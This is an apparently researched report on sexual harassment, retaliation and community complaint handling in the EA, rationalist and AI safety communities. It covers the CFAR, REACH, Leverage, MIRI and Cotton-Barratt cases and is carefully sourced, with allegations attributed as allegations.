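Retaliation can close off more jobs when gatekeepers know one another. In an invented example, Ana and Beth work in different fields, each with ten employers. Both have been harassed by a senior colleague, and both face a 20 percent chance of retaliation if they report it. The employers in Ana's field have separate funders and little contact, so retaliation would lose her only her current job. In Beth's field, eight of the ten employers share a funder and a social circle, so retaliation would close all eight to her.

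| | Ana | Beth |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of retaliation | 20% | 20% |
| Employers closed to her if it happens | 1 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Employers still open | 9 | 2 |
| Chance that at least one of these has a job for her | 92% | 44% |
| Chance that reporting leaves her without work in the field | 1.5% | 11% |

Beth's risk is about 7.5 times Ana's, although the harasser is no more likely to retaliate against her. For Beth's risk to match Ana's, her chance of retaliation would have to fall from 20 percent to under 3 percent. If we assume equal pay everywhere, no compensation and the same chance of a successful complaint, Dahl and Knepper's model predicts that Beth would put up with harassment 7.5 times as harmful as Ana would before reporting it.

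The result depends heavily on how easy it is to find work. If each open employer had a 60 percent chance of having a job to offer, Beth's risk would fall to about 3 percent, and Ana's to almost nothing. The rapid growth in AI safety funding during 2026 may have made reporting less dangerous, even though much of the money still comes from one source. A fall in funding would make reporting more dangerous, and would probably affect Beth's eight connected employers at the same time.

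### Investors and founders

Start-up founders depend on investors much as AI safety nonprofits depend on grantmakers. Investors don't employ founders, so a founder has no personnel office to complain to about an investor, and investors talk to each other about whom to back. The start-up accelerator Y Combinator, which funds young companies and introduces them to investors, ran its *Survey of YC female founders on sexual coercion and assault* (2018) with Callisto, a nonprofit that builds tools for reporting sexual misconduct. They asked 125 of the 384 women who had taken part in Y Combinator's programme whether an angel investor (a wealthy individual who backs young companies) or a venture capitalist had ever assaulted or coerced them.

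Of the 88 women who answered Callisto's survey, 19 (22 percent) reported at least one incident, ranging from unwanted sexual overtures to unwanted sexual contact, according to BuzzFeed News' *21% Of A Tech Accelerator’s Female Founders Say Investors Have Sexually Harassed Them*. If none of the 37 women who didn't answer had such an experience, the share among all the women Callisto contacted would be 15 percent. If all 37 had, it would be 45 percent. The survey shows much less about the other 259 founders, who never received it.

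Women who had not reported an incident gave fear of retaliation as a reason, according to Fortune (2018). One anonymous respondent, quoted in The Independent, wrote that venture capitalists punished women who came forward by "icing them out of social and professional situations" and denying them funding. This is close to what happens to Beth, but it is one person's account, and the survey did not measure how often investors do this. Y Combinator responded by setting up a formal way to report investors and said it would ban offenders from its community.

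### Who leaves

The best evidence on what happens to victims and attackers after an incident comes from Finland. *Violence against Women at Work* (Adams-Prassl, Huttunen and colleagues, 2024) identified assaults between colleagues in police reports from 2006 to 2019 and linked them to official records of employment and income. It followed victims and attackers for years and compared them with similar workers who had not been involved in an incident.

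The Minneapolis Fed summarises the changes in employment after five years:

| | Man attacks woman | Man attacks man |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in attacker's employment rate | 5.5 points | 11 points |
| Fall in victim's employment rate | 8 points | 4 points |

When a man attacked a woman, she was more likely than he was to end up out of work. Men who attacked women lost half as much as men who attacked men, although the attacks on women were more serious on average. Adams-Prassl and colleagues attribute part of the difference to the attackers' economic power.

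The Adams-Prassl team found that firms where a man had attacked a female colleague went on to employ fewer women, but only if their managers were men. Attackers were less likely to keep their jobs at firms that women managed. Hiring through existing networks did not change, which the researchers take as evidence against the idea that women were warning each other away from firms where attacks had happened.

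The Finnish results are a poor guide to what follows an unwanted advance at a house party. They concern assaults reported to the police, which are far more serious than most harassment, and everyone in the data had an employer who could dismiss somebody. But they do show that managers can change who bears the consequences of an incident, even after the police know about it.

### Rules that someone enforces

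Many of the places where AI safety researchers meet have no manager. Police and courts can deal with crimes anywhere, but often no one is responsible for handling lesser misconduct between people with different employers.

Research field sites can have a similar gap when the home university's rules seem far away. For *Signaling Safety* (2017), Nelson, Rutherford and colleagues held half-hour telephone interviews with 26 respondents to their 2013 survey of field scientists to find out how conditions differed between sites. They chose interviewees to cover a wide range of experiences. Twenty-three were women, and 23 were anthropologists or archaeologists. Two researchers coded the transcripts, and the team then sorted the field settings by whether they had rules about conduct and whether anyone enforced them.

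The text gives a total of 54 settings, but the categories in the chart add up to 52. Of those 52, rules were absent or unclear in 34, present but unenforced in 5, and enforced in 13. Interviewees described sexual assault only in settings where rules were missing or nobody enforced them. Settings with unenforced rules were about as bad as those with none. Where rules worked, leaders usually explained them at the start, followed them and acted on violations. At one site, a researcher who had harassed a peer had to leave.

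Thirteen settings is a small sample. If assault happened in one setting in ten regardless of the rules, there would be a one-in-four chance of finding none among thirteen. The cause is also uncertain. A director who harasses people is unlikely to enforce rules against it, so enforced rules may partly be a sign of a decent director. Nelson and colleagues add that people with bad experiences may have been more willing to talk.

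The interviews also show that mistreatment, or complaining about it, can affect someone's career beyond one workplace. One student's adviser denied her food and threw things at her in the field. When she complained to her university, administrators did nothing, no other professor would supervise her, and she left the programme. The adviser took on three new students the next year. Another woman left a hostile site but still had to stay on civil terms with the man responsible, because her research was in his region and everyone there knew him. Five interviewees said bad experiences in the field had led them to leave their career path, and eight said their careers had stalled.

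A single authority over everybody in AI safety would not necessarily prevent abuse, because the person in charge can be the offender. In the worst case that Nelson and colleagues describe, the offender was the head of the site, and the junior women there had to protect each other from him. A dominant funder could do a lot of good by requiring its grantees to have working complaint procedures, since it can reach dozens of organisations at once. But it would also judge complaints about its own staff and their friends, unless somebody independent handled those.

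Interviewees at the better sites valued approachable directors who listened to junior people, but several warned that removing the hierarchy entirely did not work, which fits Freeman's argument.

### Universities have rules too

Universities have policies, complaint offices and compulsory training, yet surveys still find high rates of harassment there. The military has more rules and a stricter chain of command than any university, and its rates are higher still. These rates are hard to explain if informality causes harassment. The National Academies conclude that standard policies and training have not been shown to prevent it. They say institutions often design these measures to limit legal liability, and wrongly assume that people will report promptly without worrying about retaliation.

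The universities' record fits the gatekeeper argument better if dependence and weak enforcement cause the harassment, because universities have plenty of both. But it also means that the informality of AI safety doesn't show that the field is worse than a university. It might have about the same amount of harassment, with fewer places to report it.

A second difficulty is that most harassers are not gatekeepers. The National Academies found that, across workplaces, peers harass more often than superiors do. In one sample of women working in academia, 42 percent had experienced harassing conduct from men below them in rank. Most harassment consists of sexist remarks and insults, which people can make without controlling a grant. The share of men matters as well. Women in the US federal courts who worked almost entirely with men were 1.68 times as likely to experience gender harassment as those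 in balanced groups. EA's members are mostly men, so it might have a problem even if its money came from many independent funders.

Dependence on gatekeepers explains why well-connected offenders go unreported more convincingly than it explains how much harassment there is overall. A peer who is a gatekeeper's friend may also be protected in this way.

Informal communities may also have advantages. Cathy Levine, a critic within Freeman's own movement, defended small groups without formal structure in *The Tyranny of Tyranny* (1974), in the magazine Black Rose, and called Freeman's essay destructive. A modern version of that defence would start with how much easier it can be to leave. A doctoral student who leaves her adviser may lose years of work, while an AI safety fellow can finish a short programme and apply elsewhere. People in EA and AI safety also criticise their own leaders publicly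 on forums that allow pseudonyms, whereas a university complaint usually goes into a confidential process. Friends can also help by believing someone before any committee has met.

Nobody seems to have measured whether these advantages reduce harassment. How much it helps to be able to leave depends on where a person can go. A safety researcher whom an AI company or a university would readily hire can leave a bad situation without anyone's permission. Someone who wants to stay in grant-funded work may find that the next organisation has the same funder, and that the person she is avoiding attends its events.

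## The first cases and community panels, 2018 to 2021

By the end of 2018, someone in EA or the rationalist community with a complaint about another member could go to Julia Wise, CEA's community liaison, whose work later became part of the Community Health team. Friends also passed on warnings privately. In the San Francisco Bay Area, two community organisations had set up panels of members to hear disputes, one in 2017 and the other in 2018. In 2018 a woman who had alleged sexual harassment in the community died. Her death neither proves nor disproves her allegations.

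### The man CFAR's panel cleared

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) ran workshops on reasoning and self-improvement, and some people in AI safety joined the community through them. In 2017 it appointed the Alumni Community Disputes Council, a panel of three unpaid volunteers, to hear disputes and recommend action. The panel's most serious known case concerned a man whom CFAR's statements call Brent.

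According to the account CFAR published in March 2019, he began commenting on LessWrong in 2012 and moved into a rationalist group house in Berkeley two years later. He attended two workshops, worked at three other events as a volunteer or contractor, and made friends with some of the staff, which he said would raise his social standing. Many staff members sometimes found him manipulative or unethical. They kept him away from a number of events, but decided case by case and had no policy.

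In 2017 CFAR nevertheless let Brent help at a camp for high-school students. He persuaded a CFAR employee to ask the camp director to let him invite one student, a minor, to leave early and join him at Burning Man, a festival in the Nevada desert. He then invited the student, who had decided not to go by the time other staff stepped in. The student does not believe the episode was harmful. CFAR stopped inviting Brent to youth programmes, but he could still come to other events.

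In January 2018, one of his former partners brought allegations of abuse to the panel. In April the panel recommended against banning him, and CFAR's two leaders followed its advice. In September, three posts on the blogging site Medium alleged that he had repeatedly violated people's consent and done lasting harm.

CFAR responded within days. It banned him provisionally, closed the panel and apologised. It said a provisional ban was a sensible precaution for any allegation of this kind, proven or not. In March 2019 it called the allegations credible and said it believed he had physically, sexually and emotionally abused at least two of his partners. This is an organisation's finding, but a thin one, because CFAR did not set out its evidence or include a reply from him. CFAR's statements about its own mistakes are admissions.

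### Why the panel failed

One of the three panel members worked for CFAR, where some staff were friends with the accused man. CFAR does not say whether the panel member was one of those friends, but a complainant could reasonably have wondered. The panel also reported to CFAR's leaders, so it was only partly independent.

A volunteer panel cannot make anyone testify or hand over messages, so its investigation depends heavily on whom it decides to ask. CFAR admits that it never made sure the panel had studied how to investigate alleged abuse. As a result, the panel had no policy on when to contact more of an accused person's former partners. Similar complaints from people who have not discussed them with each other are much harder to explain away than a single former partner's complaint, which can look like the aftermath of a bad break-up.

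Nobody at CFAR had searched online for his older writing either. CFAR thinks a search would have alarmed its staff, partly because they might have found that several other communities had already thrown him out.

The panel then wrote a report that left out the allegations to protect the complainant's privacy. CFAR's leaders received a short summary that did not mention abuse and repeated the accused man's stories about himself almost word for word. CFAR later compared it to a "pro-Brent press release" and said its leaders should have noticed that something was wrong.

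By April 2018, several people at CFAR had part of the picture:

| | What they knew | What they did not know |
|---|---|---|
| The panel | The former partner's allegations | Much of what the September posts described |
| CFAR staff | That he could be manipulative; some knew of his invitation to the student | In most cases, that anyone had alleged abuse |
| CFAR's two leaders | The panel's summary | What the former partner had alleged |

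Only the leaders could ban him, and they had not seen the complaint. The panel could have told them, without revealing the complainant's identity, that a former partner had alleged abuse, how many people it had interviewed and what it could not establish.

When the Medium posts came out, the panel emailed a number of people in the community to defend its investigation. In the email, it revealed the complainant's name and claimed that the posts contained nothing new. CFAR said this claim was false, although most of the information in the first post had been in the original complaint.

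The email also treated the panel's recommendation as a verdict on the man, though the panel had only considered whether CFAR should ban him from its spaces, given the information available. A panel might reasonably decide against a ban because it has too little evidence, but people who hear only the decision will probably think the panel has cleared him. CFAR acknowledged that, without the Medium posts, the decision might have made it easier for people to trust him.

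The LessWrong essay *Community misconduct disputes are not about facts* uses the case to argue that communities usually fight over the character of the accused and the accuser, and how much the accusation matters given both, rather than over what happened. So an accused person's friends may talk about how much good he has done, and accusers may exaggerate because they fear that the plain truth won't be enough. This fits the panel's report, which dwelt on how the man saw himself. But the panel also lacked facts that more interviews might have given it.

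CFAR's September statement did not mention that the man had worked at its events or that some of its staff were his friends. CFAR disclosed those facts six months later, in an account that some community members had advised it not to publish because the length might suggest that CFAR felt largely responsible for the abuse. CFAR said it knew of no serious harm from his involvement in its events. However, it had heard from many people who regretted his effect on their lives, and from many who had met him at a CFAR event or trusted him more because they saw him there.

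CFAR also said it would be more cautious about invitations and had made it easier for staff to veto a guest. These changes are sensible, but CFAR assessed its own mistakes and remedies, and it described no outside check on whether the new rules worked.

### The Berkeley panel

Members of the rationalist and EA communities opened the Berkeley Rationality and Effective Altruism Community Hub (REACH) in the spring of 2018. People came to the centre to work and attend meetups, and it rented out some of its rooms. It logged 909 visits by about 300 people between late April and the end of August.

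After some users said in a July survey and meeting that they found the centre's social norms confusing, Berkeley REACH (2018) told its supporters that it had written a code of conduct. It was also setting up a panel to handle disputes and vet the "stewards" who could host events. Unlike CFAR, REACH let its users vote for the panel, provided they had donated at least $50, volunteered for five hours or run three events. A published code and an elected panel resemble the remedy Freeman recommended for hidden elites. Still, the vote was limited to people who were already involved, which left out newcomers.

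Comments under Berkeley REACH's *REACH Panel Nomination Form* (2018) describe a planned panel of about ten members, three or four of whom would take each case. The panel would be that large because the work was likely to burn people out. Each side would probably choose one member it trusted. Letting each side choose could have prevented the kind of doubts raised about the independence of CFAR's panel. It would work less well for a newcomer complaining about a popular regular, since the regular might have several friends on the panel and the newcomer might not know anyone.

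The panel came too late for a case that was already pending. In June, REACH's organiser had asked a man to stay away until there was a process for investigating reports about him. Hoffman, who was a close friend of the man and had been giving money to the centre, objected in *Why I am no longer supporting REACH* that months had passed without an investigation. He wrote that neither he nor the man knew the details of the accusation, and that a community space, unlike a private home, should explain its bans to its members.

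The organiser replied under Hoffman's post that the main accusation was already public on Twitter. Other people had then made confidential reports, which together seemed to warrant an investigation, but the organiser had never run one. Choosing a panel took two rounds of nominations and a vote, and the new panel immediately had to deal with a more urgent case. The organiser said that the request to stay away was not a ban, and that the man had lost interest in coming unless he could hear the details of the reports. The organiser would not share them without the reporters' consent, but regretted the delay. The man does not answer the accusation in that exchange, and it remains an allegation.

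Hoffman was hardly neutral, but he had a point about the delay. Asking someone to stay away is a reasonable first step if reports suggest a risk to others. After five months with no inquiry, it works much like a permanent ban imposed without giving the accused a chance to respond. The organiser could have helped both the man and the people who reported him by naming an investigator and setting a date for a decision, without revealing who had made the reports.

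### Leverage Research

In October 2021, Zoe Curzi, a former researcher at Leverage Research, published an essay on Medium about her time there. Her allegations were mainly about psychological control. The philosopher Geoff Anders had founded Leverage in 2011, and in 2013 it hosted the first EA conference, in the house where its staff lived. The staff tried to improve their own minds with techniques that Anders and others had developed, which they often practised on one another. Most of the staff left in 2019, when Anders broke up most of the organisation.

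*My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (Taylor, 2021) quotes a passage in which Curzi describes trainers doing intense psychological work on their own housemates and friends, and on people whose funding they decided. Senior people did this work on their juniors, almost never the reverse. Curzi also wrote that people who left signed an informal agreement not to speak badly of Leverage, and that it took her years to trust her own judgement again. By the end, some staff believed that colleagues could pass harmful mental "objects" or "demons" to them, and she described months of near-constant terror that others would invade her mind.

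Laurenson's *The Inside Story Of Leverage Research 1.0*, which professional fact-checkers reviewed, is the most detailed reporting on Leverage. Many people lived in buildings that Leverage's leaders controlled, and foreign staff had visas that depended on their jobs. Leverage also guarded its information closely. When one woman tried to copy files from a server for her work, she triggered an alert that made it look as though she was hacking the system. She left soon after the argument that followed.

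An employee in this position might lose her salary, her room, her right to stay in the country and most of her friends if she fell out with her superiors. Her trainer might also know her worst fears. If she objects to a session, the trainer can treat the objection as another psychological problem to work on. Leaders who use this control to make her continue or keep her quiet are abusing their power, even if nobody has made a sexual advance.

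On July 4, 2018, Emily Crotteau, a researcher, called a meeting about the safety of "bodywork", a practice in which one person touched another to change their mental state. Colleagues at the meeting reported effects including panic attacks and paralysis, and she recommended slowing down. She says that Anders then rebuked her for making people less willing to experiment. Anders does not dispute the rebuke in his explanation, but says he believed that she and her friends were trying to monopolise bodywork. According to Laurenson, bodywork was also a good way to impress funders, which gave Leverage a financial reason to keep going.

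Pressure also came from peers. Tee Barnett, who joined in 2018, told Laurenson that members of his working group asked him to stop seeing a good friend because they thought he was unknowingly passing on mental objects. He refused and left the group.

Anders apologised to Curzi in writing, saying that he had not expected the effects she described and had become too absorbed in theory. He has also admitted to a secret relationship with a colleague, which he hid from an employee he was involved with at the time, and called it "the worst thing I've done". Laurenson reports that many staff believed his romantic choices affected who received the organisation's resources, but does not establish whether they did.

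Leverage also handled a woman's complaint alleging sexual abuse and misconduct by a senior member. Anders says an internal investigation concluded the man had "acted with bad judgment". The man denies any wrongdoing and says the complaint came from a former girlfriend who was not a co-worker. The finding is weak evidence either way because Leverage was investigating one of its own senior people.

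Former colleagues dispute parts of Curzi's essay. One member of her working group told Laurenson that many of her specific claims were the opposite of what had happened. Others said the word "séance" was misleading, although staff did use it. Laurenson also found little evidence for Curzi's claim that the work caused someone to have a breakdown. Still, many of the same people expressed support for Curzi. Leverage did its own interviews and concluded that perhaps three to five of about 43 members had had very negative experiences overall.

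One of Laurenson's main sources is a close friend, and she knew several employees socially. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommends grants for Jaan Tallinn and other donors, gave her a grant for the work. Tallinn had also given Leverage its first $100,000. She discloses all these ties, and nothing suggests that Tallinn influenced what she wrote. But the ties show how hard it is to find someone who knows the community well and has no connection to the people involved.

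### MIRI and CFAR

Curzi's essay encouraged Jessica Taylor to write about the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded. Taylor had turned down a better-paid job at Google to work there from 2015 to 2017. She argues that most of what people found troubling at Leverage also happened around MIRI and CFAR between 2017 and 2019.

By her account, MIRI became much more secretive as its leaders came to expect powerful AI sooner. She says managers told researchers not to ask one another what they were working on, and to go through an executive instead. She also says people discouraged her from publishing an estimate of when such AI would arrive, arguing that open discussion could bring it closer and make the world less safe, and that executives discouraged her from revealing things that might damage MIRI's or CFAR's reputation.

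Taylor also describes "debugging", in which one person helps another find and fix mental habits. She says there was an unspoken hierarchy of who could debug whom, and that CFAR's head did much of the debugging. She had heard that CFAR mixed these sessions with discussions of staff conflicts that could end with someone leaving. If so, an employee who disagreed with a manager might have ended up discussing what was wrong with her own thinking.

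Taylor also says she had a psychotic break in October 2017, which involved psychedelic drugs, and spent one to two weeks in a psychiatric hospital. She knew of at least three other people in the immediate social circle who had been hospitalised, and she thinks the environment contributed, though she acknowledges that not all of them worked for MIRI or CFAR. Responsibility was also harder to assign than at Leverage, because CFAR's circle was a loose mix of staff, friends and people who came to events.

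In the first comment under her post, a psychiatrist offers a different explanation, arguing that most, and perhaps all, of the people who became ill belonged to separate groups hostile to MIRI and CFAR. One of these groups had allegedly encouraged paranoia and heavy drug use, and discouraged people from seeking treatment. In the psychiatrist's view, MIRI was right to worry about Taylor's beliefs when she was unwell. The psychiatrist admits to being biased and to lacking "hard evidence of all these points".

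Four hospitalisations are not enough to show which explanation is right. Nobody has counted how many people belonged to the circle, so we can't tell whether four is unusually high for a group of young adults, some of whom took psychedelics. Both explanations could also be true, since someone made vulnerable by drugs might have suffered from being told that a careless blog post could endanger the world.

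Taylor's evidence about secrecy is stronger, because she describes rules she worked under. A CFAR staff member replied that neither organisation made people promise not to criticise it, and that CFAR staff criticised CFAR more often than they praised it. Taylor says that nobody pressed her to sign such an agreement when she left, although MIRI had pressured members to sign a non-disclosure agreement during an earlier legal dispute.

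Taylor does not describe anyone threatening her job or her home, so her account is weaker evidence of abuse of power than Curzi's. MIRI also had a real reason for secrecy, since it believed some research could be dangerous if it spread. But Taylor found that the secrecy rules made it hard to talk about the pressure to stay quiet. An organisation can avoid this problem and still keep dangerous research secret by letting staff take complaints about their managers to an outsider who has agreed to keep the research confidential.

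## The 2023 press reports and the trustee who resigned

Until 2023, people who alleged harassment in EA or the rationalist community mostly did so on Medium, LessWrong or the EA Forum, which CEA runs. On February 3, 2023, TIME published the accounts of seven women, and on March 7 Bloomberg published a feature based on interviews with eight. One of the men TIME described, without naming him, was a trustee of Effective Ventures, the pair of linked British and American charities that CEA was then legally part of. CEA's contact person for complaints had known about his conduct since 2021.

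### What the women told TIME

TIME interviewed more than 30 current and former effective altruists and people who lived among them. Seven women alleged conduct ranging from harassment to coercion and sexual assault. Much of it took place in the Bay Area, and some in three other states and abroad. Many asked TIME not to name them or the men, because a small number of people and organisations in EA controlled the best jobs.

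TIME checked the accounts by speaking to others involved in the incidents and to people the women had confided in soon afterwards, and by reviewing documents and screenshots from the time. Such checks make it unlikely that a woman made up her story for a reporter, but they seldom settle what happened between two people in private, so most of the accounts remain allegations.

Keerthana Gopalakrishnan, who gave her name, said that men at informal EA gatherings had pressed her three times in one year to join polyamorous groups and had shamed her when she refused. In November 2022 she had written on the EA Forum that the culture put women's safety at risk and that men controlled most of the access to funding. One commenter called her post "bigoted" against polyamorous people, and another thought it would "pollute the epistemic environment", that is, make it harder for the community to reason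 well. She took the post down.

Another woman said she met a prominent man in AI in 2018, when she was 22 and in college and he was nearly twice her age. She said he defended sexual relationships between adults and minors over dinner, and she felt he was grooming her. Her roommate confirmed that she had described the conversation. A woman who had dated the same man years earlier alleged that he had once tried to assault her while she slept. CEA's Community Health team could not be sure who he was, but thought he resembled someone it had banned from its events almost five years before.

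### The house in San Francisco

TIME's longest account concerns a shared house where about a third of the residents were effective altruists. The house had no formal tie to EA but regularly hosted EA events. A man and a woman ran it, signing the lease and managing the rent. In late 2021 the man's ex-girlfriend, who had met him at an EA conference, told his co-leader that he had committed sexual misconduct. The co-leader said he had also once climbed into her bed without her consent. She told the other residents and recommended that he step down. Both women say the residents then turned against her.

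In a shared document where the residents discussed the matter, one wrote that between 1 and 10 percent of people have committed sexual assault, depending on the definition, which implied a 27 to 96 percent chance that "you are living with someone who has done something horrible". The arithmetic is right for the chance that at least one person in a house of about 31 has committed an assault, but that has little to do with whether this man had, now that two women had accused him.

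A resident then suggested a mediator, a technology product manager known locally for handling such disputes. According to the female co-leader, the mediator told them that the worst outcome would be destroying the man's career, and that they should never go to the police. The mediator replied that people had misrepresented her words, that she believed the women, and that she often advises against involving the police because it can retraumatise victims. She recommended that both leaders resign, because others had told her that the female co-leader was using the allegations to seize power in the house, but only the man did.

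He denied both women's allegations. He told TIME that his ex-girlfriend had never accused him of anything during their four-year relationship, and that the co-leader was using the claims to control the house. Both women filed reports with the San Francisco police, who confirmed receiving them but would not describe any steps they had taken.

The same mediator had earlier looked into a coercion claim against a man she was dating. She told TIME that she did not consider this an official mediation, and she recommended that he see a coach. The accuser said friends soon began cutting her off in text messages so similar that they might have come from a template. The residents and friends in these cases relied on whoever was available, as CFAR did with its volunteer panel.

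The Community Health team had heard about the male co-leader a year before the article and decided not to admit him to any more CEA events. He had attended one about five years earlier. Excluding him was the main power CEA had over him, but it changed nothing for the women in the house.

### What Bloomberg added

Some of the same women spoke to both publications, so the groups of seven and eight include fewer than fifteen women in total. Five of the women in Bloomberg's feature alleged sexual assault or misconduct. Bloomberg gave more space than TIME to what happened after women complained.

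One woman said a prominent AI researcher had sexually abused her. She said that after she confronted him, employers withdrew job offers, conferences cancelled her talks and organisers disinvited her from AI events. Others in the community told her that her allegations were holding back AI safety. Another woman reported an AI researcher she had dated to the police. She said people questioned her mental health to discredit her. She moved to Canada, where she still works in AI.

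If the first woman's account is accurate, several employers and conferences retaliated against her at once. She withheld the man's name and her own, so outsiders cannot test her account or ask the employers why they changed their minds.

Some community members thought the feature was misleading because it left out the dates of many incidents and implied that old problems were still going on. They pointed out that some of the accused were already unwelcome at community houses and meetups. The complaint is reasonable about the dates but less convincing as evidence that the community deals with offenders. Women are freer to let a journalist print identifying details when the community has already taken their side, so the cases readers could recognise were likely to be the ones that had ended best.

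### A source tells her own story

In June 2023 one of TIME's sources, an AI researcher using the pseudonym Lucretia, published her story on the EA Forum "without media distortions". She had worked on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. She alleges that sexually abusive men with links to AI safety harmed her career, and that an AI community in Silicon Valley retaliated when she reported harm.

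TIME's headline attributed the toxic culture to effective altruism. Lucretia wrote that she loved parts of EA and did not mean to attack it, and she sees the danger in the wider AI and start-up scene. The causes she lists include wealthy researchers surrounded by young women who need a way into the scene, investor money that moves through personal connections, and parties in shared houses with no one to police them. She thinks women may be safer in companies with HR departments.

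She also warns against untrained mediators and investigators, and alleges that the accused man appointed one himself. She advises women to ask trusted women about a man before relying on him, in effect joining a whisper network, but notes that victims are often newcomers without such friends.

### Owen Cotton-Barratt's admission

TIME also described an "influential figure in EA" who picked out promising students and steered them towards sought-after jobs. He arranged for a woman to fly to Britain for a job interview. She was surprised to find she would be staying at his home, and he made an explicit sexual remark to her about himself.

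In *A statement and an apology*, dated February 20, 2023, Cotton-Barratt (2023) identified himself as the man. He said the events had happened more than five years earlier and that he had made significant mistakes. By his account, he and the woman were friends experimenting with being unusually frank, including about sex. He said he had suggested her as a candidate but took no part in the hiring decision. He also said he was a researcher at the time and only later took on a role connecting people with jobs, though he could see why she had perceived him as having that role.

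An early draft of his statement mentioned "feelings of mutual attraction". He removed the phrase after checking the draft with the woman, because that had not been her experience. He now thinks she felt pressure to match his manner. He had known that employers and grantmakers hold power over people, but had been "pretty blind" to the power that came from being older and more central in the community. A person with such power may believe that a junior friend welcomes his attention, because she has good reasons not to tell him otherwise.

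He disclosed four other times he had expressed attraction in ways he regretted. He had resigned from the board of the British charity, Effective Ventures UK, on February 11. He also stopped taking on new mentees, recommending people for funding and organising events, and said he would decide with his therapist when to resume.

Commenters under the statement objected that this pause had no minimum length and that no outsider would have a say in ending it. One pointed out that his career had consisted largely of advising funders, hiring junior researchers and hosting workshops, often residential ones. That kind of work offers many chances to repeat the mistake. The objection about oversight is hard to answer, since his own judgement had been the problem.

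### What CEA's contact person knew

The British board announced the resignation in a statement by Zabel, Beckstead and colleagues, which appeared alongside an account by Julia Wise, CEA's community liaison. Wise had learned of four situations involving him, in this order:

| How Wise heard | What she did |
|---|---|
| From a third party, with nearly all the details coming from Cotton-Barratt | Asked the woman whether she had concerns, and got no reply |
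| In 2021, from the woman later quoted in TIME | Spoke to him and some of his colleagues; he apologised to the woman |
| From another woman, whom Wise had asked on a hunch | Did not think it as serious on its own |
| From Cotton-Barratt himself, a few months before the article | Did not contact the woman |

Wise told the woman who came to her in 2021 about her own friendship with Cotton-Barratt. The woman thought it was unhealthy for EA that powerful people were so closely connected, but they went ahead because neither she nor Wise could think of a better option. Wise did what the woman asked, and the woman wrote that she felt relieved.

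But since 2020 Cotton-Barratt had been a trustee of the charity that employed Wise, and he could still influence other people's funding and careers. Wise had told Toby Ord, who was then on the same board, but only in his role as Cotton-Barratt's colleague at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre. She had told her manager, Nicole Ross, part of the story. As at CFAR, the people with the authority to act did not have the information, and the full boards learned of it only after TIME published.

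Wise had explained in August 2022 that she weighed the harm to an accused person if a report was wrong against the harm to others if it was right, and kept any restrictions as private as possible. This approach protects people against false accusations, but it works only if whoever imposes the restrictions knows every setting in which the accused has influence and can monitor them all, which Wise could not do.

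Readers also asked CEA whether it was more lenient with people whose work it valued. The Community Health team answered under Catherine Low's *Plans for investigating and improving the experience of women...* (2023) that the value of someone's work makes no difference after a serious offence such as assault. It said it had made about five exceptions to its bans in seven years and thousands of conference applications, for example when a victim feared that a ban would put her in more danger. In cases of hearsay or minor conduct, such as uncomfortable flirting "without a significant power difference", it would sometimes advise on reducing the risk and let a grantmaker or admissions team go ahead if they saw a lot of value in the person. This distinction is difficult to apply when the senior person does not notice the power difference, as Cotton-Barratt did not.

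### The law firm's investigation

The two Effective Ventures charities hired the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills to investigate Cotton-Barratt's conduct and how the Community Health team had handled it. The investigators read messages from the time and interviewed Cotton-Barratt, Wise, Ross, Ord and several women whom Wise knew to have had relevant dealings with Cotton-Barratt. They were therefore likely to miss anyone who had never come to Wise's attention.

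EV, as the charities are known, published the boards' conclusions in February 2024. The boards unanimously found that:

- On several occasions he had expressed sexual or romantic interest in women who were younger and less influential than he was, and multiple women were upset by it.
- Wise had told him that his behaviour was inappropriate before some of the later instances.
- He did not consistently acknowledge conflicts of interest, though he had stepped back from at least one professional decision.
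- In at least one case he kept trying to contact a woman after she had asked him to stop.
- Some of the women could not easily avoid him, for instance while staying at his house.

The boards called this sexual misconduct that had caused substantial harm, and thought he should have foreseen at least part of that harm. They did not find that he had assaulted anyone.

Cotton-Barratt replied that the impression the findings gave was "broadly accurate". He said his actions had been wrong and harmful, and he accepted the sanctions. He disputed the finding about the repeated contact, and according to a commenter under EV's post, his written response mentions documentary evidence against it. Only the boards and their lawyers have seen the full report, so nobody else can judge the point. The rest of the case has all three grades of evidence, first an allegation in TIME, then an admission and then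 a formal finding.

EV banned him from its activities for two years from his resignation. The ban covered jobs, contracts, volunteering, events and membership of its coworking spaces. Before returning, he had to complete training on sexual misconduct, and he would need the boards' permission to attend overnight events or rejoin a coworking space. During the ban, the boards could veto any grant to him from an EV project.

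Half of the two years had passed by the time EV announced this, although CEA had already been keeping him away from its events. A bigger weakness was that EV's projects were becoming independent organisations, and the boards acknowledged that their decisions would bind a project only while it remained part of EV. This was one reason they published so much. The sanctions from the most formal inquiry EA had held until then would soon be little more than advice, and they had never applied to funders or employers outside EV.

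Some people who knew Cotton-Barratt argued that he had been clumsy rather than predatory, and that two years was a long time. Another commenter replied that well-meaning people who underestimate their power may be a more common source of harm than deliberate predators. Intent helps predict whether someone will change, but the boards' second finding shows that good intentions and a private warning from a friend had not been enough.

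The boards also found that the Community Health team had made important mistakes, none of them deliberate. They saw no clear evidence that friendship had biased Wise, but the team had no procedure for passing a friend's case to a colleague, no rule on when to inform the boards and few checks on her decisions. It had also not followed up enough with at least one of the women. The boards considered suspending or dismissing staff but instead ordered written policies. Wise apologised. She said she should have asked the women's permission to get a second opinion, and should have told Cotton-Barratt more clearly what he had to change.

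### EA or the Bay Area?

The women in TIME's report blamed EA's mostly male membership, the overlap between members' friendships and jobs, its polyamorous subculture and its closeness to the rationalists. Wise questioned how anyone could separate "a community problem" from "a Bay Area problem", since some of the accused had little to do with EA beyond attending one event years earlier.

She was right about some of the cases, including the house in San Francisco. But the account with the firmest evidence concerns a trustee of a British charity and a guest at his home in Britain, and Bay Area party culture cannot explain it. This case also best fits the structural argument, because the man had informal power over careers, the woman had to stay at his home for a job interview, and the person who took her complaint was his friend and worked for the charity he helped to govern.

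Where the boundary lies matters for deciding who should act, since CEA could not have governed the house and the residents could not have removed a trustee. It makes little difference to a woman invited to a party by someone who might recommend her for a fellowship. In Future Perfect's *Why effective altruism struggles on sexual misconduct* (2023), a Vox journalist who considers herself part of EA asked whether the movement could police itself.

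### Polyamory

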